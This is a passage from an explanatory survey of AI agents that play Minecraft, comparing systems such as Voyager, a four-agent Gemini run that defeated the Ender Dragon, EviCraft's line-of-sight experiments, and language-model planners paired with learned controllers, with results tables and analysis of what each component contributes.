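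Mirror also relies on a hand-written program to order its steps. The program checks the inventory, the character's health and whether a menu is open, then chooses the planner's next text prompt. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that their agent couldn't manage a task that lasts up to an hour without such a program. So in both of the best offline agents, the designers set the order of the subgoals.

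Another version also did without the recorded human actions. The second network started from random weights and learned only by playing. It tried to follow the planner's frames, with some noise added to its actions, and then trained on what its actions had actually produced. If the planner showed a block breaking and the agent did something else, the planner would propose breaking the block again from the new situation, until the noise happened to supply the right action and the network learned from it. After 140 hours of play without any reward, this agent made a stone pickaxe in 73% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 16%, but it found no diamonds.

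Mirror starts from random button presses and learns to collect wood through the native interface, but its planner learned from thousands of hours of people playing Minecraft, so it is not the counterexample to the earlier theory that it first appears to be. The planner gives the agent a human prior over what should happen on the screen, though not over which buttons to press. It also means that Mirror only has to find one missing action at a time, not a whole sequence. With this help, an agent can learn which buttons to press without learning them from people.

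## Language models that play by writing programs

Mirror had to learn which buttons to press, but the agents in this section use the code interface. A language model writes short programs, and the Mineflayer library carries out commands such as walking to a point, digging up a block or crafting an item. The researchers didn't train these models in the game, so the agents' abilities there come from the models' earlier training, the instructions, the software around the model, and what the agents find out as they play.

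This interface removes the obstacle that stopped the VPT agent with random weights, because one line of code can find a tree, walk to it and collect the wood. A model trained on a lot of JavaScript and text about Minecraft will probably write a line like that early on. In the terms of the earlier theory, its prior is over programs, and useful programs are common in it.

### How Voyager works

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early agent of this kind. It uses GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, through prompts alone and never changes its weights.

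An automatic curriculum chooses each task by prompting GPT-4 with the overall aim, which is to "discover as many diverse things as possible", and with the agent's inventory, health, surroundings, and completed and failed tasks. The next task should be new but not too hard, such as mining three logs. The prompt excludes building tasks because a text report can't confirm that a building looks right. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, adds background by asking and answering questions about the game.

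GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task. The prompt includes hand-written functions for exploring, mining, crafting, smelting and fighting, with examples of how to use them. The program runs, and three kinds of feedback go into the next prompt. The game reports progress, for example that an iron chestplate needs seven more ingots. The code interpreter reports errors. In one case GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist, and the error led it to make a wooden axe instead. Finally, a separate GPT-4 call judges whether the agent has done the task and suggests a fix if it hasn't. Wang and colleagues call this self-verification. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task and may come back to the old one later.

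When a program succeeds, Voyager adds it to a skill library. GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. For each new task, Voyager looks up the five programs whose descriptions fit best and puts them in the prompt, so new programs can build on old ones. In a test of 309 lookups, the right program was among the five 96.5% of the time. Because Voyager learns by adding text, a new skill can't damage an old one the way weight updates probably did in the VPT run without a KL penalty.

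### Voyager's results and ablations

No language-model agent worked in Minecraft without modification in 2023, so Wang and colleagues adapted three general prompting methods, ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, as baselines for Voyager. Each method had three runs of 160 prompting iterations. Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the baselines, and traveled 2.3 times as far. The table gives the average number of iterations each method needed to make its first tool of each material.

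| Method | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Reflexion | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without the skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

Voyager's often-quoted speedups of 15.3, 8.5 and 6.4 times for wooden, stone and iron tools are relative to AutoGPT. Its one diamond tool was a sword, according to the lists of collected items.

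The ablations measured how many different items the agent found. Replacing the curriculum with random choices from 101 items cut the count by 93%, since many of the random targets were too hard to attempt out of order. Removing self-verification cut it by 73%. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with GPT-3.5. Without the skill library, it progressed well early on and then leveled off. It also did worse without the game's progress messages, without the interpreter's error messages, or with a hand-written list of ten tasks leading to a diamond, but the paper only plots these results. The hand-written list was bound to do badly because it aims at one item and the score counts variety.

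A second experiment gives a better idea of what the library adds. Each agent started in a new world with an empty inventory and was asked to get a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass, with three attempts at each and up to 50 iterations per attempt. GPT-4 broke each task into subgoals for both Voyager and AutoGPT. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts. Without the library it succeeded in 11, but needed roughly 26 to 36 iterations instead of 18 to 21. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in four with Voyager's library. For Voyager, the library therefore mainly saved time, and the way it checks and rewrites its programs was probably more important. AutoGPT also received the game's messages and the interpreter's errors, but it had no self-verification. The two systems differ in other ways too, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

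Voyager's setup doesn't test whether it can recover from death, because the character kept its inventory when it died. Its programs also picked up the crafting table and furnace after use, so GPT-4 never had to remember where it had left them.

*Ghost in the Minecraft* (2023), another early system, gave its language model a memory and knowledge about the game, both as text. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, group it with systems that added Minecraft-specific planners, knowledge, memory or learned skills to a language model. They note that the long tasks in this line of work mostly ended at diamond tools.

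### Four Gemini agents and the Ender Dragon

Scientific American reports that Jeff Clune, one of the VPT researchers, considers killing the Ender Dragon an even bigger target for AI than finding diamonds. The dragon, the game's final boss, lives in a separate dimension called the End. To get there, a player first has to enter another dimension, the Nether, through an obsidian portal and collect blaze rods and ender pearls there. The player crafts these into Eyes of Ender, which point the way to an underground stronghold and activate its portal to the End.

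Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that four agents had done all of this, starting with nothing in a random world. Each agent was a copy of the company's general-purpose coding agent, running on the Gemini 4 Argon model. Each controlled its own character through Mineflayer. It received text about its position, health, inventory and surroundings, and then wrote the next program. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds.

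The instructions about the game were a single paragraph that made defeating the dragon the only objective, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and left the players to divide the work. The agents also had the general instructions they get in any environment, such as to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, record lessons in a shared memory and report honestly. They had no curriculum, game strategy or hand-written skill library. A fifth agent watched for signs of cheating but didn't play.

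The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. The researchers estimate that the run cost about $520 at the model's introductory list price. Ten minutes in, one agent proposed a division of labor in the game's chat, another answered with a different plan, and they soon settled into roles. They lit the Nether portal after an hour and 42 minutes and the End portal after 13 hours and 17 minutes. They spent nearly all the remaining time on the dragon.

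Faldor and colleagues claim the first end-to-end completion of Minecraft by AI agents without a world scouted in advance or game-specific tools written by people. Two hobby projects had reported killing the dragon a few weeks earlier, but with help of this kind. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, on Normal difficulty, where monsters do more damage. That run took around three hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. The other combined a planner with a model that selects actions, and it played a known speedrun world on Peaceful difficulty. The Gemini run shows how far a model can get without ready-made tools, though it played much more slowly.

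### Three tests on the dragon run

The run easily passes the first test, which is to complete a chain of dependent steps. Faldor and colleagues count 13 steps from bare hands to the dragon, and some were hard. To find the stronghold, an agent called janesick threw two Eyes of Ender from different places and had a program record each one's flight every 50 milliseconds. Each throw gives a line on the map from its starting point in the direction of flight. The stronghold should be where the two lines cross, so the program solved for that point. The estimated position was 1.3 kilometers from the agents' village and 43 meters from the actual portal room.

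On the way there, an agent called auratian drowned while carrying all twelve eyes. Items that a dead player drops vanish after a few minutes, so the team could have lost hours of work. Auratian and janesick each told a third agent, bulicame, exactly where the eyes were and the minute they would disappear. Bulicame collected them with two and a half minutes to spare, which counts as recovery under the second test.

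The dragon fight tests whether agents change their approach when blocked. Ten crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed this out and worked out how to reach them without a pickaxe, by stacking dirt next to a pillar, punching the crystal and digging back down. The team destroyed all ten within the next four hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last one. But the portal had already been open for more than seven hours when auratian suggested this. Guides to the game routinely explain that the crystals heal the dragon, so the model had almost certainly read about them, yet the team took a long time to apply what it probably already knew.

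The agents also died on purpose to reset the dragon. It had gotten stuck, which they could tell because their programs read its internal state, including the number of its current behavior phase. Seventeen and a half hours in, all four agents jumped into the void within six minutes of each other. They died and respawned at their beds, which left the End empty, so the game unloaded it and reset the dragon. Human players use the same jump as a shortcut. An agent that had only learned to avoid dying wouldn't jump, and the jump makes sense only as a means to another goal. The number of deaths is therefore an imperfect measure of failure. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) lists 351 deaths from ordinary monsters, 69 from the dragon, 67 from drowning, 57 from falling into the void and 47 from lava, and at least some of the void deaths were deliberate.

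The researchers chose these episodes from 27 hours of play, and they don't report how often rescues or new methods failed. About 22% of the programs ended in an error. The 27 hours were a single run, the first they launched, so it can't show how often the setup would succeed. They also acknowledge that the game was set to Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill the player, and that the model had learned a lot about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training. Another limit they acknowledge is that Mineflayer lists nearby blocks even behind solid rock, where no human player could see them.

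### Ore that the agent has never seen

This last limit affects nearly everything code-writing agents do underground. When a program uses Mineflayer to find diamond ore, the library searches all the terrain the game has loaded around the character and returns the coordinates of any match. The agent can then walk or dig straight to a diamond it has never seen. Its success might reflect persistence, or the library might have done the hardest part by finding the diamond.

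Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCraft*, built an environment to measure the difference. They identify three ways for information about the world to reach an agent. The system can include it in the model's input, the model can ask for it, or a tool can read it while carrying out an action. Earlier projects had restricted the first and sometimes the second, but their tools could still read everything. In EviCraft, all three use the same set of records, K_t, which the environment updates at every step:

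K_t = U(K_{t−1}, e_t)

Here e_t is what has just happened in the world, such as a block coming into view or breaking, and U is the rule for what to record. The researchers can change U without changing the model, the tools or the world.

In the line-of-sight condition, the environment casts rays from the character's eyes in every direction and records the first surface each ray hits, up to 64 blocks away. It also records blocks that the character touches or breaks, and it deletes the record of any block that has been out of view for 20 seconds. The agent still perceives more than a human player would, because it sees behind itself and in the dark and always identifies blocks correctly. In the loaded-state condition, the records include every block and creature in the terrain loaded around the character, down to the bottom of the world, which matches what Mineflayer provides.

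To check that no information leaked, Yi and colleagues ran the same script in pairs of worlds that differed in one hidden fact. In one pair, the character stood in a sealed room, and the location of a diamond outside differed between the two worlds. When the script could access only what was in the character's line of sight, it behaved the same way in both worlds and mined nothing, but when it could access the loaded state, it found the diamond in both.

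In the main task, Survival, the agent starts with nothing and plays for an hour of game time, not counting the time the model spends thinking. Its score is the value of the furthest milestone it reaches out of 22, from 10 points for a log to 150 for a diamond and 300 for an active End portal. Six language models each played five times in each of ten worlds under both conditions. All had the same prompt, 46 ready-made abilities to call from their programs, and seven hand-written guides to topics such as mining and combat.

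| Model | Score with line of sight | Score with loaded state |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154.4 | 198.0 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 139.6 | 176.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 | 177.8 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 | 168.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122.0 | 157.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46.2 | 56.2 |

The three mid-sized models with "Flash" in their names got a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs with line of sight and in 76% to 94% with loaded state. The condition made much less difference before that point, and 82% to 92% of their line-of-sight runs reached an iron pickaxe. Of the line-of-sight runs by Kimi, the strongest model, 72% got a diamond, but only 12% reached obsidian and none reached the Nether. With loaded state, 82% of its runs reached obsidian and 52% reached the Nether.

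The researchers then changed one part of the setup at a time for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash.

| Condition | Score | Runs with a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Line of sight, forward view only | 126.8 | 10% |
| Line of sight | 139.6 | 32% |
| Line of sight, twice the time | 147.0 | 46% |
| Loaded state inside tools only | 165.6 | 80% |
| Line of sight, but through solid blocks | 174.2 | 86% |
| Loaded state | 176.8 | 90% |

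Letting the agent see through solid blocks closed 93% of the gap between the two main conditions. Giving only the tools access to the loaded game state closed 70% of it, although the model could still query only things it had seen. Much of this effect came from a tool that digs a tunnel until it finds a given kind of block. In 737 of 851 calls, the tool returned a target's coordinates before breaking any blocks.

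Yi and colleagues also split the task into 11 stages and ran each separately, supplying whatever the stage required. In the five stages that involve no searching, such as making stone tools, DeepSeek succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts with line of sight and 149 with loaded state. In the five that require finding something hidden, it succeeded in 41 of 150 attempts with line of sight and 125 with loaded state. In the remaining stage, killing blazes, the agent usually died in both conditions. For the diamond stage, 30 volunteers used the same abilities and the same line-of-sight records, shown as a 3D picture. They succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts, twice as often as the model, so the records contained enough information for a better searcher to find diamonds more often.

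In a second task, which rewarded finding as many kinds of items as possible, agents without loaded state dug blindly between 2.2 and 22.8 times as often as agents with it. In the diamond stage, they traveled more than twice as far. This behavior is consistent with pursuing a goal and failing to reach it. Judging agents by diamond count would therefore underestimate the persistence of those without loaded state and overestimate the search ability of those that read it.

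The Gemini team used Mineflayer without a line-of-sight restriction, so its agents could locate ores and structures they hadn't seen. EviCraft didn't include Gemini 4 Argon, and nobody knows how the dragon run would have gone under that restriction. Recovering the eyes and attacking the crystals don't depend much on seeing through rock, though both used exact coordinates. The dragon reset depended more directly on internal game data. EviCraft is also limited because agents built for Mineflayer can't run in it unchanged, its main agent doesn't have Voyager's curriculum or growing library, and its separate stages used only one world and two models.

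### What the model, the prompt and the loop each supply

All these agents combine knowledge from the model's training, help that people wrote into the prompt or the tools, and a loop that runs programs and returns the results.

| System | From the model's training | From people, in the prompt and tools | From the loop during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Recipes, the order of tools, JavaScript | An aim, rules for choosing tasks, hand-written functions | Errors, a check on each task, stored programs |
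| Gemini team | The route to the dragon, how to use Mineflayer | One objective, general working habits | Errors, shared notes, the agents' own helper functions |
| EviCraft's agent | Recipes, programming | 46 abilities, seven guides, the main milestones in order | Results of each program, a plan the model can update |

EviCraft provides the clearest evidence of the model's contribution. It gave six models identical help, and their line-of-sight scores ranged from 46 to 154. Voyager's drop with GPT-3.5 is further evidence that the model matters. Neither result shows how much of the difference comes from knowledge of Minecraft and how much from general skill at programming and planning. One could find out by changing the game's recipes and ore depths so that what the model had read about them would be wrong.

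People can put a lot of knowledge about the game into the prompt. Voyager's includes an example program that searches for iron downward, with a comment that iron ore is usually underground. EviCraft's guides give the depths of the ores and recommend a mining pattern for diamonds. But the Gemini agents finished the game without such help, so a strong model in 2026 doesn't need a written strategy. Yi and colleagues also tried DeepSeek in a simpler system that made one tool call at a time, with no programs, plan or guides. Its line-of-sight score fell from 139.6 to 119.8, or to 127.0 with a more basic set of tools. They warn against comparing these scores too closely because the prompts and tools differ, but the agent kept most of its score without all of that help.

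The loop gives the model facts about its particular world and corrects its mistakes. GPT-4 asked for copper swords, which don't exist in the game, and tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. In the Gemini run, an agent warned the team after 19 minutes about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, and the agents included a function with the fix in 655 of their programs. The loop also caught false reports, as when a program announced a success that hadn't happened and auratian corrected it two minutes later.

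The goal came from the prompt in every case, and so did some of the persistence. EviCraft's prompt tells the model to keep working toward the next milestone until the run stops. The Gemini agents shorten their context (the text the model can read at once) when it gets too long, and their instructions tell them to save their current work and next steps in memory first. Dreamer 4 had to get its next steps from its experimenters, while the Gemini agents kept their own list, but people had built the memory and told the agents to use it.

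### Language models have already trained on reward

Developers had already trained the models behind these agents with reinforcement learning on other tasks, so the agents don't show what pretraining does alone, even though nobody rewarded them for playing Minecraft. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on reward from human ratings of its answers before Voyager used it. Developers of more recent models also commonly reward them for solving math and programming problems, which teaches them to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. Faldor and colleagues don't describe how Google trained Gemini 4 Argon, but they used it as a coding agent, and coding is one of the main areas for this kind of training.

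An agent playing Minecraft through Mineflayer tests a program, reads the error and tries again, and the same behavior earns reward on programming tasks. The Gemini agents might have learned to persist from text by people who kept going, from reward on software tasks, or from both. Comparisons between the models can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in size, data and reward training at once.

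A direct test would run the same system with two versions of one model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. The earlier version might need a few example turns in the prompt to use the tools properly. If it wrote sensible programs but gave up after the first few errors, that would suggest the knowledge came mainly from pretraining and the persistence from reinforcement learning.

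## Language-model planners paired with learned controllers

Voyager and the Gemini agents relied on a library written by programmers for walking, digging and crafting. In most of the systems below, a trained network called the controller does this instead. The language model plans by issuing subgoals, such as crafting a table. The controller is a policy π(a_t | s_t, g) that receives the subgoal g with each observation and picks every action until the subgoal is done.

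One reason to separate the planner from the controller is speed. Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, found that a language model took about a second on average to respond during Minecraft play, and a player takes 20 actions in that time. Their agent ran at 13 steps per second when the controller had to wait for each instruction, and at 38 when the planner worked in the background while the controller kept going.

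The split also helps researchers locate an agent's goal, because they can remove or replace one part and see what the rest still does.

### Early planners and their controllers

*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent called DEPS. A language model writes a list of subgoals, at least 13 for obtaining a diamond, and a controller trained by behavioral cloning carries them out one by one. If a subgoal fails, a program describes the agent's situation in text, and the language model explains the failure and revises the plan. The explanation might be that the agent needed a stone pickaxe and had only a wooden one. When several subgoals would do, a small network estimates how many steps each would take from the current position, and the agent favors the quickest, such as chopping acacia trees in a savanna rather than looking for oaks.

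On 71 tasks, DEPS nearly doubled the success rate of earlier language-model planners that used the same controller. Wang and colleagues call it the first planning-based agent to obtain a diamond. When they gave an earlier planner a perfect controller, it still failed much more often in Minecraft than in two simpler test worlds. It failed even more often with a learned controller, so both the planner and the controller contributed to the failures.

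Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks*, trained their controller without demonstrations. Their agent, Plan4MC, has a separate small policy, trained by RL, for each skill, such as milking a cow. When the agent started far from its target, success rates on five skills ranged from 0% to 40%, compared with 14% to 99% when it started closer. The researchers therefore trained another policy only to explore, with a reward for covering new ground, and ran it before the others. They also used a pretrained model that gave extra reward when the screen matched a description of the skill. Crafting took a single action.

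Plan4MC used a language model only before the agent started playing. GPT-3.5 listed what each skill consumes, requires and produces, and an ordinary search program worked backward from the target item to choose the next skill. On ten tasks that involved iron ore, the agent succeeded in 27% of episodes, compared with 3% for a version that consulted a language model during play. It progressed as far as making an iron pickaxe after 7 million training steps, which is few for RL in Minecraft.

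*JARVIS-1* (2023) describes a planner that also takes in images and looks up plans that worked before. *MineEvolve* (2026) reports new runs of DEPS and JARVIS-1 with the same controller and five newer language models. On seven tasks that included mining diamonds and making diamond tools, DEPS succeeded 2% to 4% of the time and JARVIS-1 8% to 10%. These runs compare the planning methods under the same conditions, but they don't reproduce the original agents.

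### Teaching a controller words for its own behavior

Tang and colleagues designed Instruct-to-Act to learn from reward and also take instructions. It uses a DreamerV3-style agent with 800 million weights. Its main addition is an input e_t, the current instruction encoded as a vector by a pretrained language network. When there is no instruction, a placeholder replaces it and the controller plays on its own.

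They had no human play to attach instructions to, so they labeled the controller's own play afterward:

1. The controller plays without instructions, and the software stores what happens.
2. The software picks random stretches of 1 to 20 steps, at most a second of play, until they cover half of the stored data.
3. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, sees frames from a stretch, the actions taken and a note on what counts as success in the game. It writes a short command that would lead a competent player to act this way, such as "Mine stone blocks with a wooden pickaxe".
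4. The controller trains to repeat those actions when it receives that command.

In the last step, the agent is trained by behavioral cloning on its own behavior. The loss is standard, except that the policy π(a_t | s_t, e_t) also depends on the instruction. DreamerV3's usual training on predictions and reward continues alongside it. The controller also learns to estimate whether it has completed an instruction, and the planner uses this estimate to decide when to send another.

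Labeling lets the planner call on abilities the controller already has. It doesn't directly add new ones, since the controller can only copy things it has already done. Suppose the controller builds a furnace in one episode out of 50. If GPT-4o has labeled a few of these successes, the planner can tell the controller to build a furnace whenever the agent has enough stone. In terms of the earlier theory, the instruction makes likely a behavior that is rare in the controller's own play.

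The method uses pretraining but no demonstrations. The controller's visual input comes from pretrained image networks, and the method relies on GPT-4o's pretrained ability to recognize mining visually. The controller never learns from human actions, so it has no human behavioral prior like VPT's.

### The matched comparison

Tang and colleagues compared the full system with each of its parts, using the same observations and actions. In the Minecraft task, the agent starts with nothing and tries to obtain a diamond. The score is the total milestone reward per episode, averaged over many episodes.

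| Agent | Score on the diamond task |
|---|---|
| Controller alone | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o choosing the actions itself | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o instructing the controller | 11.7 |

The full system beat both the controller alone and GPT-4o alone in all seven environments tested, which include Atari games and a cooperative cooking game. Of the four single-player environments, Minecraft was the only one where GPT-4o alone did better than the controller alone, perhaps because knowing the item sequence helps so much there. But in Crafter, a two-dimensional game that also has a chain of tools, the controller scored 12.6 and GPT-4o scored 8.7.

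These scores can't be converted into diamond rates without knowing what each item was worth, which the paper doesn't specify. If every item were worth one point, as in Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 experiments, 11.7 out of 12 would mean a diamond in most episodes. But Tang and colleagues also list a score of 12.3 for JARVIS-1, which would be impossible on that scale. On the scale of the MineRL contests, an agent would earn 11 points for just a log, planks, sticks and a crafting table, so 11.7 would be a poor result.

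The gaps are also uncertain because the table gives no error margins. In a separate test where GPT both labeled the training data and planned, the score was 10.0 instead of 11.7. The settings presumably differed, but this 1.7-point gap is larger than the full system's lead over GPT-4o acting alone. The full system's lead over the controller alone is better supported, since a planner helped in nearly every reported test.

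### Whether the instructions have to mean anything

An agent could do better with a planner for reasons that have little to do with language. The cloning step might help by itself, for example by reinforcing the controller's existing behavior. To check this, Tang and colleagues retrained the controller with different kinds of labels, using Alibaba's Qwen-VL-2.5-72B as the planner throughout.

| Labels during training | Score on the diamond task |
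|---|---|
| None | 8.2 |
| Random strings | 8.3 |
| Labels for clusters of similar actions | 8.9 |
| Sentences from templates | 9.9 |
| Commands written by a language model | 11.1 |
| Labels from the game's internal data | 11.4 |

With random strings as labels, the controller scored practically the same as with no labels. It still had to copy its own actions and still received text as input, but the text was unrelated to its behavior. The benefit therefore comes from learning which words go with which behavior. The wording doesn't have to be fluent or varied, since template sentences gave more than half of the improvement, and labels from the game's data did at least as well as a language model's commands.

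This experiment changed the labels only in training. The planner always sent sensible instructions during the test, so the experiment doesn't show how a well-trained controller responds to nonsensical or bad ones.

Another test measured how reliably the controller follows instructions. One of the researchers watched videos of it attempting 200 new instructions from each of three planners in Minecraft, and judged that it completed 190 to 194 of each set. The failures mostly came from vague instructions such as "explore a bit more". GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, agreed with the researcher's judgments in 93% of cases across the games tested. But the planner usually asks for something sensible, which the controller might have done anyway. Tang and colleagues don't report how often it would have, so the accuracy figure overstates how much the instructions control its behavior.

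### One controller, five planners

*MineEvolve* tests removing and replacing the planner on a larger scale. The controller is STEVE-1, which builds on VPT's approach and follows short text or image instructions. The 70 tasks range from wooden tools to diamond equipment, and the agent starts each with an empty inventory. The table gives percentage success rates for STEVE-1 alone and with the weakest and strongest of the five language models tested as planners.

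| Task group | STEVE-1 alone | With GLM-4.7 | With GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 25.6 | 97.4 | 99.2 |
| Stone | 18.7 | 91.2 | 94.8 |
| Iron | 2.5 | 50.6 | 60.1 |
| Gold | 0.0 | 8.6 | 16.7 |
| Redstone | 0.0 | 29.1 | 36.5 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 10.9 | 18.9 |
| Armor | 0.0 | 22.1 | 29.0 |
| All 70 tasks | 7.3 | 48.4 | 54.9 |

Without a planner, the agent rarely gets past stone tools. The planner may not account for the whole difference, because its prompt lets it assign each subgoal to STEVE-1 or to separate routines for crafting and smelting. If STEVE-1 alone had to do its own crafting, the comparison also measures the value of those routines. Their effect could be large, since smelting stopped the VPT agent that started from the foundation model.

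Replacing one language model with another changed the overall success rate by at most 6.5 percentage points, while changing the planning method had a larger effect. With GPT-5.5 and the same controller, success was 32% with DEPS's planning method, 44% with JARVIS-1's and 55% with MineEvolve's.

MineEvolve's method consists mainly of careful record-keeping. After each subgoal, a program notes what changed in the agent's position and inventory and what kind of failure occurred, if any. It also computes a progress score:

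p = λ_x · V/(ε_x + V) + λ_v · D/(ε_v + D) + λ_g · p_goal

V is the variance of the agent's position during the attempt, D is the total change in its inventory, and p_goal measures progress specific to the task, such as how far smelting has got. The λ values are weights, and the small constants ε keep the first two terms between zero and their weights. If the score is below a threshold and the subgoal isn't finished, the program marks the agent as stuck. The measure is crude, since an agent that paces back and forth over a wide area would get credit for moving.

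The language model then turns successes into reusable steps, and repeated failures into remedies that specify when they apply and what to do. Software rejects vague remedies, such as trying again. In one example, the agent kept walking into a bank of earth on its way to a tree. The remedy was to break the dirt block first, so the planner added that step and kept the rest of its plan.

On the 42 harder tasks, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus as the planner, the system succeeded 37% of the time using these detailed records, 30% using free-form written reflections, and 27% using only a success or failure signal. As the system accumulated remedies, its success rate on hard tasks kept out of the practice episodes rose from 25% with no stored knowledge to 35% after 400 episodes, although no weights changed.

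The agent changes its means when blocked, which is the third test of sustained behavior, but a hand-written program detects when it is blocked. Without the details that program provides, the language model is still told that something went wrong but has less information for choosing what to do instead.

### Memory without a learned controller

Another 2026 system, described in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026), has no learned controller. Its language model sends key presses or calls short scripted procedures, such as walking to a coordinate or mining straight ahead. The scripts read the game's state at every step but contain no instructions for harvesting a tree or building a portal. The agent can write its own procedures as it plays.

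Its memory is a folder of files. The software saves each screenshot with the agent's position, action and result, and keeps an index that the model can search. The model writes the other files, which hold facts about the world, procedures that worked, and a plan that it sees on every turn. The plan remains when the software resets the model's context.

Each agent's score is the number of milestones it reached, out of 10 on the way to a diamond and 24 on the way to killing the Ender Dragon. The time limits correspond to 10 and 30 minutes of play. Each figure is an average of three runs with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model.

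| Memory | Diamond task (of 10) | Dragon task (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Text log (an earlier method) | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Saved screenshots and notes (an earlier method) | 9.7 | 12.7 |
| Full file memory | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| File memory without saved screenshots | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| File memory without the index | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| File memory without periodic revision of notes | 9.0 | 9.0 |

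The tenth milestone is the diamond, so all three runs with the full memory obtained a diamond. The 16th milestone on the dragon task is picking up netherrack, which means the agent had reached the Nether. None of the agents killed the dragon.

Su and colleagues conclude from the drops in the last three rows that every component contributes. Oddly, though, with any one of these components removed, the agent reaches fewer milestones on the dragon task than the two earlier methods, which have simpler memories. The components might depend heavily on each other, or three runs might be too few to trust. The large gap between having memory and having none is easier to believe because it appears with all three language models they tried.

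In this setup, death resets the inventory and any changes to the world, but the agent keeps its files. In one run, it compared a saved screenshot with its current view, recognized the entrance to an iron mine from its previous life, and dug in to get ore. In another, it worked out that one of its procedures had caused a death in lava by releasing the sneak key, and it stopped using that procedure. These are good examples of recovering from setbacks and changing methods, but the researchers selected them and don't report how often such behavior occurs.

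In a controlled test, new agents had to find iron, diamond or gold in a world that an earlier agent had explored. One of 12 succeeded without the earlier agent's files, and 11 of 12 succeeded with all of them. Partial files helped only if they covered the discovery of the target ore. The agents therefore use what the files contain, but a file that gives a diamond's location also removes the hardest part of the search.

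The researchers also found that, on the diamond task, the agent chose a new destination in 17% of turns that followed its opening an old screenshot, compared with 7% of turns without an image. In 42 of 48 cases, the new destination was the place in the screenshot. They conclude that retrieval determines where the agent goes next, but the counts can't rule out that the agent looked up a place because it was already thinking of going there.

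### Which part holds the goal

We can locate an agent's goal by asking what we would have to change to make the agent pursue something else. In Plan4MC, we would change the target item that the experimenter gives to the search program. Each skill policy learned from rewards for its own short task, and no network represents the whole route to an iron pickaxe. In the file-memory agent, we would change the prompt and the plan file.

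The source of the goal is less clear when the controller has trained on the same milestones that the planner pursues. Without its planner, Instruct-to-Act's controller scores 70% as high as the full system, whereas STEVE-1 alone succeeds about an eighth as often as MineEvolve. One would expect a difference like this if reward had taught Instruct-to-Act's controller to pursue the item sequence, while STEVE-1 had mainly learned to carry out short requests. The two tests use different tasks and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive, but Instruct-to-Act's goal is probably in both the planner's prompt and the controller's weights.

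This overlap also helps when the planner is slow. In Minecraft, the next instruction arrived about 51 steps, or two and a half seconds of play, after the controller signaled that it had finished the last one. The controller kept acting in the meantime.

The clearest evidence on bad planning comes from the cooking game Overcooked, where two agents have to divide the work. Tang and colleagues examined 100 failures. In 96 of them, the planners had given both agents nearly the same job, and in three, a controller had failed to follow its instruction. The controllers followed instructions even when they made no sense for the team, so in these cases the planners determined what the agents pursued. However, each instruction was reasonable on its own, and the controllers' reward had also trained them to cook.

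None of these Minecraft studies reports giving a reward-trained controller an instruction that conflicts with its reward, such as leaving exposed iron ore alone and collecting flowers. If the controller followed the instruction, the planner would determine what the agent pursues. If it went back to the ore, the instructions would only be steering a goal the controller already had. The reported scores are consistent with either possibility, because the planners' instructions were for the same items that the controllers were rewarded for obtaining.

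## Agents that take instructions: following a goal and having one

A controller's goal input g can be a sentence, an image or a video. How much the network learns to use g in predicting the next action depends on the training data. If the network can already predict well from the screen alone, it can learn to ignore g almost entirely.

### Captions as instructions

Baker and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to make VPT steerable. About 17,000 hours of their web video had closed captions of the player's speech, and players often announce their plans. The researchers cut the video into 30-second pieces and turned the captions in and around each piece into a vector. They added the vector to the network's representation of every frame and continued behavioral cloning.

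They tested the agent with seven sentences, running 1,000 five-minute episodes for each. The agent traveled significantly farther when given "I'm going to explore", and it collected more seeds, wood or dirt when the sentence mentioned them. But they couldn't get it to pick flowers or hunt, and a sentence about building a house had no visible effect.

In another test, the agent had a crafting window open and materials to use, and it was given a sentence naming the item to craft. The sentence had no significant effect on what the agent made. When the agent had the materials for a stone pickaxe and was told to make a wooden one, it often made the stone one anyway. Players with those materials nearly always make the better tool, whatever they are saying, so the caption adds little to what the network can predict from the screen.

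### STEVE-1 and hindsight relabeling

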